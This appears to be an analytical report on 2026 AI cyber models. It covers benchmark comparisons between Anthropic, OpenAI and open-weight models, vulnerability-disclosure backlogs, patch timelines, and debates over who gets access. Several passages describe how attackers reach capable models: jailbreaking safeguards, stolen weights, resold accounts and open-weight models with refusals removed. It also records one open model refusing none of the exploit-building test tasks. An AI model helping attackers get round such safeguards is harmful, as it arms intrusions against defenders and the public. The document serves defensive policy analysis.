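| ExploitGym, September and November | GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4%, GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1% | OpenAI |

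GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 1.8 points higher than Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a difference of about 27 of the 1,507 flaws, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Epoch thinks scores are close to the highest achievable on this benchmark, partly because some descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, so the lead is very weak evidence of which model is better.

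ExploitBench can hide much of the difference between two models when one of them reaches the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a perfect score for Astra, and Goryachev (2026) gave 78.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes Astra look about a quarter better. OpenAI also tried a version built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. On this version, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 39.0% for Astra and NeuralTrust reported 11.5% for Sol, so Astra scored more than three times as high. The models may also have seen some of the older flaws in training, which would raise both scores on the original test.

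The ExploitGym scores for the two Cyber models come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). If 65% is the most a model can score, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about three-quarters of the exploitable flaws. But in June Neowin had reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, well above the 32.1% that OpenAI published for that model's successor in November. OpenAI is unlikely to have replaced the model with one so much worse at its main task. It is more likely that the test conditions changed, in which case scores from different launches aren't directly comparable.

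Comparisons with Anthropic's models need the same care. According to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the Claude scores OpenAI compared with Astra's on ExploitGym did not come from Fable 5.1, the publicly available Claude model.

Benchmarks can also understate a difference in practical work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, nearly six times the 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same research tools. OpenAI ran this test as well, and some of the gap could come from GPT-5.6 Sol refusing such requests, if OpenAI left its refusal training in place.

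### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

In a review published on 11 June, Epoch tried to settle whether Mythos Preview was a leap in cyber skill, as Anthropic had presented it. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch assessed finding flaws and writing exploits separately, and came to different conclusions about each.

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and fitted a trend to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend and GPT-5.5 was 2–3 months ahead. The uncertainty is large, with overlapping 90% intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. The index also mixes results that different organisations obtained in different ways. Epoch still considered Mythos Preview's advantage in exploit development clear.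 This is consistent with Anthropic's own tests, in which Mythos Preview often achieved arbitrary code execution and earlier models rarely did.

Epoch had two explanations for why so many people had seen a tie. Some comparisons used the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used the stronger April version, which Glasswing members received, but on benchmarks where both models already scored near the maximum. ExploitBench and ExploitGym were new and hard enough to show a difference between them.

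The evidence on finding flaws was more ambiguous. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain the increase, but so could the credits Anthropic had just given Glasswing members to search for vulnerabilities. Nobody tested an older model with the same budget and code, which would separate the two explanations.

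Some evidence suggests that older models would have found many of the same flaws. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

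The software around a model can matter as much as the model. SC Media described a test by the code-security company Semgrep on one kind of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see the record they ask for. Models scored higher for finding real flaws and lower for raising false alarms. No Claude model scored above 37% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. When Semgrep's own software directed the models to the right parts of the code, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53% and GPT-5.5 scored 61%. This was a single run on a single dataset, but it suggests that a defender with a good tool and a slightly worse model can do better than one with a slightly better model and a poor tool.

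Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area was mostly in judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms. These strengths may help an overworked maintainer more than a longer list of suspected flaws would.

### Harder tests in the autumn

By December UK AISI had a much harder range. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but the later OpenAI models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all the runs they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that UK AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

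A result this lopsided is convincing even with few runs. It shows that OpenAI made a large advance within a few months, but not whether OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic, because UK AISI had not yet published results for other labs' models on this range.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits of the test: UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI team responded to the attack, and a configuration mistake let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Although both models had a perfect record, the median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

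Progress was also uneven across the skills an attack requires. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. But Astra scored 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

Google's models are hard to rank against their rivals. Epoch's review includes a test of complete attacks on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% and Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. But Gemini 3 Pro is an older model, so its score isn't useful for judging Gemini 4 Argon or Carbon.

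### Anthropic's forecast and how long the lead lasted

Anthropic made several predictions about when rivals would catch up, and later reports tended not to distinguish between them. On 8 April Axios (2026) paraphrased Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as expecting other companies to release models with similar powers in six to 18 months. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a shorter estimate that month. Washington Technology's *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) quotes him predicting similar systems from other companies "in a few months".

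The shorter range of 6 to 12 months comes from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June. The company expected that by the end of that period "many other AI companies will have Mythos-class models", and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. This forecast differs from Graham's because it starts eight weeks later and requires many companies to catch up, while his could come true if only one or two did.

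It is too early to call the June forecast wrong, since its window opened only on 2 December 2026 and runs to June 2027. OpenAI is the one rival with strong comparative results so far. SC Media mentions developers in China and Japan who compared their systems to Mythos, but a company's comparison of its own product with a famous rival is weak evidence. Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, told SC Media in the summer that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits.

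Graham's forecast has held up badly. Six months from the launch of Mythos Preview would have been 7 October, but GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on expert capture-the-flag tasks just 16 days after that launch. The two models were also close on CyberGym, where GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Axios reported that Mythos Preview reproduced known vulnerabilities on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases, apparently on the same benchmark. On The Last Ones, ten runs of each model were too few to show whether Mythos Preview kept any lead over GPT-5.5.

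Mythos Preview's lead lasted longer in writing exploits than in finding flaws, where it may never have had a large lead. Epoch still put it well ahead in writing exploits on 11 June, 65 days after its launch. SC Media later reported that GPT-5.6 had passed it on ExploitBench, which must have happened before OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, 125 days after the launch. On that evidence, the lead lasted roughly between nine weeks and four months, which fits Clark's "few months" better than Graham's range.

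These figures measure how long OpenAI took to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April. Anthropic had meanwhile released Mythos 5, which Epoch judged modestly better, so OpenAI may still have trailed Anthropic's best model when it passed Mythos Preview. For defenders, Mythos Preview is the relevant comparison because Anthropic's access restrictions cover only its own models.

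## How long do defenders need to turn early access into installed fixes?

OpenAI took between nine weeks and four months to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits. To benefit from a lead of that length, defenders have to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed before the lead ends. Finding a flaw takes very little time compared with the later steps. For open-source software, the best available estimate of the time from the first private report to an installed fix is three to five months.

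### One Linux flaw, from scan to deadline

In April 2026 researchers published a flaw nicknamed Copy Fail, which let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine become its administrator. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* reported that the code-scanning tool Xint Code had used a language model to scan the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for "about an hour". The scan led to a short, reliable script that worked on many versions of Linux. Voss, who traced the faulty code's history, puts the time to a patch at eight days.

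A corrected kernel still has to reach every product that contains a copy of the old one. Windows, for example, can run Linux programs through a component called WSL2, which has its own kernel. Borecraft (2026), a security bulletin, warned in early May that the published exploit still worked on a fully updated copy of WSL2. Microsoft planned to ship the fix on 12 May. Attackers were using the flaw by 1 May, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Federal civilian agencies had until 15 May to patch.

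About an hour of scanning led to eight days of repair work, and some users were still waiting for the fix or had not installed it after attacks had begun. Copy Fail was an urgent, famous flaw with a public exploit, but most flaws get less attention, and most organisations have no federal deadline.

### Where the months go

*What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the results of a study by Tuskira, a security vendor, of what happened to the open-source flaws that Anthropic found with Mythos Preview in the spring. Anthropic has published its own average for the time maintainers need to write a patch. Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, describes a survey by ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, that covers patch installation.

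| Stage | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | About an hour | Copy Fail only (The Stack) |
| Confirm | No figure, but a shortage of human reviewers causes delay | Mythos Preview's open-source findings (Anthropic) |
| Acknowledge the report | About 5 hours (median) | The same findings (Help Net Security) |
| Write the patch | 2 weeks on average | High- and critical-severity flaws (Anthropic) |
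| Test before installing | 2 to 6 weeks | Ordinary software packages (Help Net Security) |
| Install | More than 3 months at 45% of providers | Critical systems at IT service providers (Zorz) |

The two-week average probably makes patching look faster than it is. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. An average of completed repairs leaves out the slow ones, and on that date it would have left out most of the reported flaws. Many of the reports were still recent, though, and finders usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw.

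The overall figure of three to five months is Tuskira's structural estimate, not a measurement of finished repairs, and Tuskira has a commercial interest in the problem. The ENISA survey makes the estimate more believable, because nearly half of the IT service providers took over three months to patch critical systems. Those providers run computer systems for a living, so hospitals and water utilities are unlikely to be much faster on average.

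Once a flaw has a fix, installation therefore looks like the slowest stage. Part of the delay comes from poor information. About 95% of the flaws in Tuskira's sample had no public advisory yet, and most companies start serious work only once one appears. Databases and commercial scanners then have to add the flaw. One flaw in ImageMagick, a common image-processing program, can affect at least eighteen other packages, so a company may have to wait for updates from several suppliers.

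Testing takes time too, because a patch that checks incoming data more strictly may reject messages that another system has sent for years, and upgrading one component can force a chain of other upgrades. Companies and agencies that ENISA (2026) consulted expected more frequent patches to cause more service disruptions. They also worried about old systems whose makers will soon stop supporting them, after which owners may have no new patches to install.

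Many deployers were behind on installing fixes before Project Glasswing began. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026) reports that the average number of open-source vulnerabilities per commercial codebase rose from 280 to 581 in a year, based on audits by the security company Black Duck. Some of that increase reflects better record-keeping, since the Linux kernel team had begun cataloguing its own flaws. Deployers still have to decide which fixes to install first.

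Tuskira suggests asking whether the faulty code runs, who can reach it, whether attackers are exploiting it, and whether some other control already blocks them. Many fixes can wait if the answers are reassuring. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch, such as multi-factor login and secure default settings. These give organizations that are slow to install fixes some protection in the meantime.

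### What Glasswing found, and how much got fixed

Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times its usual number of patches, so at least some fixes were reaching customers.

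The open-source part of the programme is easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes counts on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) posted some of the May counts to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
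| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, and the number of patched flaws by about 3 a day. Maintainers were patching faster than in the spring, when Tuskira counted one and a half repairs a day, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. To keep up with new reports, maintainers would have had to patch flaws more than six times as fast.

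A larger queue forms before maintainers hear about the flaws. Six outside security firms check findings for Anthropic, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of them. About 28,000 other suspected flaws had neither been reviewed by these firms nor sent straight to a maintainer. Some confirmed flaws were also waiting because nobody had time to report them. An attacker with a comparable model could find a flaw that has been on Anthropic's list for months but is still unfixed because the maintainer doesn't know about it.

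Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws in the published counts had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Anthropic has a decent reason for withholding details of unpatched flaws, but outsiders have to take its word for much of the result.

Nearly five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's own ledger of individual findings. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Claude also rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. Among flaws that both had graded, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

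Garrity suspected that Anthropic hadn't reviewed the ledger carefully. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives his suspicion some support, explaining that the company lowered several totals in November after discovering that many reported flaws were duplicates of its other findings. The 94% confirmation rate counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it is good evidence that Claude rarely invents bugs but weaker evidence that a maintainer will find the next report useful. The patch count is the better measure, though it misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them.

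### Firefox, the EU and the Linux kernel

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had much better results than the typical open-source project. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that Mozilla fixed nearly 500 security bugs in one month. Mozilla employs the people who maintain the code and distributes the updates itself, so a confirmed flaw doesn't have to wait until a volunteer has time to fix it.

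Businesses that scan their own code have the same advantage. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, or about 100 a day. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't break these flaws down by severity, so some may have been trivial. Even so, the gap between this rate and the one and a half open-source repairs a day suggests that owning the code and having staff to repair it can matter more than having the strongest model.

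OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues in its own systems on the first day of a security sprint that involved more than 250 people. Its agents wrote the patches and tested them on running copies of the software. But follow-up checks found that some patches engineers had accepted into the code were not running on all of the company's machines. A small hospital would probably have trouble installing fixes everywhere too.

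European agencies have worked on a smaller scale. In November ENISA and CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, described a review that used frontier models, including OpenAI's, to examine 27 software projects. OpenAI reports that maintainers had assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84. That rate covers all the models in the review, not just OpenAI's, and only the issues maintainers had already assessed. It doesn't measure how quickly they fixed them.

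Developers have fixed four flaws that ENISA found with OpenAI's models. The most serious was in Vulnerability-Lookup, a program for tracking security flaws. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* explains that the program didn't check whether someone had already used an account-recovery link, so an attacker could use an old link to reset the password and take over the account. CERT Polska, the Polish response team, also used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. It tested each flaw on real devices, and MikroTik released fixes.

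OpenAI's largest result concerns the Linux kernel, but press accounts differ on what OpenAI counted. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, says that GPT-6 Cyber developed exploits for 948 kernel vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI reported all of them and maintainers patched them. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI prepared patches for 948 potential issues at a cost of $1.2 million. Both could be true if OpenAI produced an exploit and a patch for each issue. OpenAI also counted the exploits that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote with the same tools, which suggests that 948 is a count of exploits. On either reading, it is not a count of installed fixes.

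If maintainers did accept patches for all 948 flaws, OpenAI got more flaws fixed in one project than Anthropic's dashboard recorded across 680 projects. The cost would be under $1,300 per flaw. Supplying patches probably accounts for much of the difference, because reviewing a patch usually takes less work than writing one. Linux users would still have to install the new kernel, as they did with Copy Fail.

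### When a second lab's model helps

Another lab's model can help when it finds flaws that earlier scans missed. GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, months after Mozilla had fixed 271 with Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that GPT-6 Cyber found them because it came from a different lab, since it was also seven months newer and Firefox had gained new code in the meantime. Anthropic's own later models might have found many of the same flaws. A fairer test would be to run models released by both labs in the same month on the same version of Firefox, with equal budgets, and count the flaws that only one of them found.

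Finding more flaws is less useful to a project that already can't fix them as fast as they are reported. If its volunteers can fix three flaws a week and one lab reports ten, the backlog grows by seven a week. If a second lab also reports ten a week, four of them duplicates, the backlog grows by thirteen, and the volunteers have to spend time identifying the duplicates. The second lab leaves the project worse off unless it also brings enough help to fix six more flaws a week.

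Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. LWN, which covers Linux development, warned that additional security reports would add to the work of already overburdened kernel maintainers, and that funding alone wouldn't solve this. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, was also struggling to keep up. According to OpenUK, a British open-technology organisation, GitHub was making over 6,000 decisions a month on security advisories in the spring and still receiving more than it could review.

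OpenAI and Anthropic have both found flaws in Firefox, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel, and the curl project has dealt with both companies' programmes. It is harder to tell how often they report the same flaw. OpenAI found that 37% of the findings in its internal sprint were duplicates, but those findings all came from one company. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone else had found those first, though not necessarily another AI lab.

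Anthropic's ledger can't reveal much of the overlap in advance. For each unpublished finding, it lists a hash, a string of characters computed from the whole report, so that outsiders can later check that nobody has altered the report. If OpenAI described the same flaw in different words, its report would have a completely different hash, so outsiders could match the two findings only after the details were public.

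Overlapping reports can help a maintainer decide which flaws to fix first. If two models independently find the same flaw, attackers with a third might find it too, so the maintainer could reasonably give it priority. This helps only if someone recognises the match before the maintainer has investigated both reports from scratch.

OpenAI has tried to reduce the burden on maintainers as well as find more vulnerabilities. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check every issue before it reaches a maintainer, remove duplicates and write patches. OpenAI acknowledges that without this screening its models produce many false positives. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* reported in June that more than 30 projects had joined. This help can speed up repairs even if OpenAI's model finds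 only vulnerabilities that Anthropic's would also have found.

Neither lab can do much to speed up installation by finding more flaws, because more repairs mean more patches for the same administrators to test. A model can help them check settings or predict what a patch will break, but someone still has to choose when to interrupt a working service. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help. It says teams used this support to develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running. OpenAI's account includes no times, so it is hard to tell how much the model sped up the work.

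A health service can also respond to a vulnerability report without fixing anything. NHS England closed public access to its code repositories after receiving reports through Glasswing. The British government issued guidance on 14 May that public code should stay open by default. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, argued that NHS England was wrong to close the repositories. Hiding the code may slow down someone who hasn't seen it, but the flaws remain, and someone may already have copied the code.

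### Who should get the models first?

In May, Anthropic defended narrow access by arguing that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. It admitted organisations whose software many others rely on, so even a dentist's office benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows. The backlog supports part of this argument. Maintainers couldn't keep up with Anthropic's reports alone, so helping thousands more people scan the same open-source projects would mostly have added to the backlog.

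But a Microsoft patch won't fix the dentist's badly configured network. Many organisations also run custom software, written in-house or by a small supplier, that no Glasswing partner is likely to check. These gaps are the best reason for broad access, which OpenAI favours because it believes nobody should pick the winners in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using its programme by September.

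OpenAI also promised $1 billion for defenders with few resources, including water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. It aimed to have them use this support within about six months. Much of the money is subsidised access to OpenAI's own products, which is worth less than the same amount in cash because a utility that lacks administrators can't use model credits to hire them. OpenAI also includes training and technical help, and it acknowledges that access is useful only to defenders who have both.

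Each company's policy also suits its business. OpenAI's subsidies may win long-term customers. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and a model that seems too dangerous to sell is good publicity. These incentives are a reason to look at who got access, though they don't make either argument wrong.

Even an open application process can leave some defenders without the access they need. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for most defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed. OpenAI's own tests partly support this complaint: GPT-5.6 Sol completed hardly any advanced requests for Blue users. This matters most to researchers who must prove that a flaw is exploitable before a vendor will take it seriously.

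The effects of narrow access were clearest in Europe. Semafor's *OpenAI launches cybersecuity model to rival Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported on 12 May that almost all the institutions with Mythos Preview were based in the United States. Around the same time, Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* reported that several meetings between Anthropic and EU officials had led to no direct talks on access. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the EU instead. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank urged banks to prepare for AI-assisted attacks and said lack of access was no excuse for inaction.

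Clubic reports that, despite OpenAI's offer, ENISA spent months trying to obtain access, which the EU received in July. ENISA waited longer for Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported in September that the agency had received Mythos 5, about five months after Glasswing began. The delay was partly due to the Trump administration, which had initially blocked foreign access to Mythos, according to Clubic. Glasswing became less American over time. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the organisations added later came from more than 15 countries.

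Having a second supplier therefore helped Europe, even though its model was not much better than the first supplier's. ENISA could start using OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws about two months before it could test Anthropic's. But both suppliers are American, so the US government could restrict both. Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cyber agency ANSSI, told Clubic that France's certification scheme for cloud services protects against some of the risks of foreign suppliers but can't guarantee access if a government blocks exports.

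The European Commission is planning a blueprint, due by the end of 2026, for how labs should give European defenders access to their models, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges*. The blueprint is also meant to include contingency measures in case a lab or a foreign government takes that access away.

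## Do near-simultaneous releases leave defenders less time?

Near-simultaneous releases probably leave defenders less time, but the difference is smaller than one might infer from the release dates. A rival's release leaves defenders less time only if it helps attackers get a comparable model sooner. In 2026 open-weight models were a few months behind the leading labs, so attackers could expect to get a comparable model fairly soon even if only one lab had a gated model.

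### How attackers could catch up

An attacker can download a comparable open-weight model, steal a closed model's weights, misuse an account, or get past the safeguards on a publicly available model. Open weights would be available regardless of the number of closed labs, but each additional closed lab gives attackers another set of weights to steal, accounts to misuse and safeguards to get past.

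Open weights also let attackers work unobserved. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets, because the provider logged what they did. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, gave them a capable model without that risk. A thief who stole a closed model's weights would have the same privacy and a stronger model.

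Criminals can get access to accounts by lying about who they are, hijacking a customer's login or buying from an illegal reseller. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google says AI-powered cyberattacks are already here* that Google had seen criminal and state-backed groups seeking access to advanced models. Anthropic analysed malicious users of its own models and found that operating across every stage of an attack no longer required the highest technical skill.

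Safeguards matter most once a lab releases its model to the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, because anyone with an account can then test them. These safeguards sometimes fail. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) mentions that reports of jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, preceded the June US export restrictions on frontier models.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

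UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it has only a few of them. It also can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a cyber skill or because it couldn't keep working through a long task.

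Open-weight models were cheaper too. A full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although this helps only on tasks that V4-Pro can sometimes complete.

UK AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If they matched it as quickly as they matched smaller jumps, they would do so 4 to 7 months after Mythos Preview's release, between early August and early November.

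GLM-5.2 came closer to the closed models on some tasks than on others. In Semgrep's test on missing permission checks, it scored 39% with a simple prompt, while the best Claude model in Claude Code scored 37%. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw found. The other open-weight models scored between 17% and 23%. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* later found that some models reported certain flaws in only one or two of five runs, so a two-point lead from a single run is weak evidence of a real difference.

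eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes a second test, by the security company Graphistry, in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 investigation tasks and tied with some closed models. Neither test measured exploit writing, the skill in which Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports him. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in another test, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards.

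Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, improved on GLM-5.2 a month later. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Mythos Preview had averaged 22 in April. K3 was further behind the leading US models on exploits. The Decoder reports that it completed none of the 41 in ExploitBench, while the leading US models completed 20.

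A hundred days after Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the best open-weight model still couldn't write comparable exploits. Open-weight models were closer at finding flaws. In August, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reported that Z.ai's next model matched Claude Opus 4.8 at detection but trailed the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

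Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, expected his company to have an open-weight rival to Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so he forecast a lag of less than seven months. That is in line with UK AISI's estimate, but developers tend to be optimistic about their own products.

### What attackers have used so far

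On 11 May, Google's threat researchers reported what they believed was the first zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) says the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used open-source administration tool. Google says it caught the criminals before they could use the exploit on a large scale.

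This was 34 days after the release of Mythos Preview, but the timing doesn't show that the criminals had a comparable model. Google didn't identify the model they used and said only that it didn't believe they had used Gemini. IANS's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) treats Google's report as evidence that AI is speeding up familiar work, with no new attack techniques so far.

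The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a clearer change in the autumn. In July it had not yet seen an attack on real systems that was autonomous from start to finish, according to SecurityWeek. In November it said AI-assisted attacks had increased significantly since September, Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reported. Attackers were directing groups of AI agents with tools originally made for penetration testing. Some of these attacks broke into organisations or disrupted their services.

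The NCSC said attackers often combined these tools with open-weight models or with access from illegal resellers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. This statement is evidence for two of the four routes, open weights and misused accounts. In 2025, the NCSC forecast that most threat groups would repurpose commercial and open-source models instead of building their own.

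The autumn attacks didn't require a model like Mythos Preview. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays the NCSC's finding that attackers were using AI to look for weak passwords and badly configured services much faster, rather than exploiting new flaws or known ones that organisations had failed to patch. Releasing Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models a year apart would not have made a company with a default password on a public server any safer, because models that could find that weakness were already available.

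techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports a similar finding from the NCSC's annual review, that none of the AI use it observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. This is only weak evidence that attackers lacked a stronger model. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) points out that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the records investigators examine, so it is probably more common than anyone can prove. An attacker with a very good model might look much like a skilled human.

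### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has measured how likely a lab's cyber model is to reach attackers. The figures in the following example are therefore invented, except for the seven-month lag, which is the upper end of UK AISI's estimate.

Suppose k labs release comparable cyber models on the same day. Each model reaches attackers through theft, misused accounts or failed safeguards, independently of the others. This happens at a constant rate of 1/18 a month, so a single model would take 18 months on average to reach them. An equivalent open-weight model arrives at month 7, and the window closes as soon as attackers have any of these models.

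The labs' rates add up to k/18 a month. The chance that the window is still open after t months is exp(−kt/18), until it falls to zero at month 7. The expected window W is the area under that curve:

W(k) = ∫₀⁷ exp(−kt/18) dt = (1 − exp(−7k/18)) / (k/18)

This gives defenders an average of 5.8 months with one lab, 4.9 with two and 4.1 with three. The chance that they get the full seven months falls more sharply, from 68% with one lab to 31% with three.

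| Change to the example | Expected window with one lab | With three labs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 months | 4.1 months |
| Half of each lab's risk comes from a weakness that all labs share | 5.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Better safeguards and security halve each lab's risk | 6.4 months | 5.3 months |
| The open-weight equivalent arrives at month 4 | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |
| No open-weight equivalent ever arrives | 18 months | 6 months |
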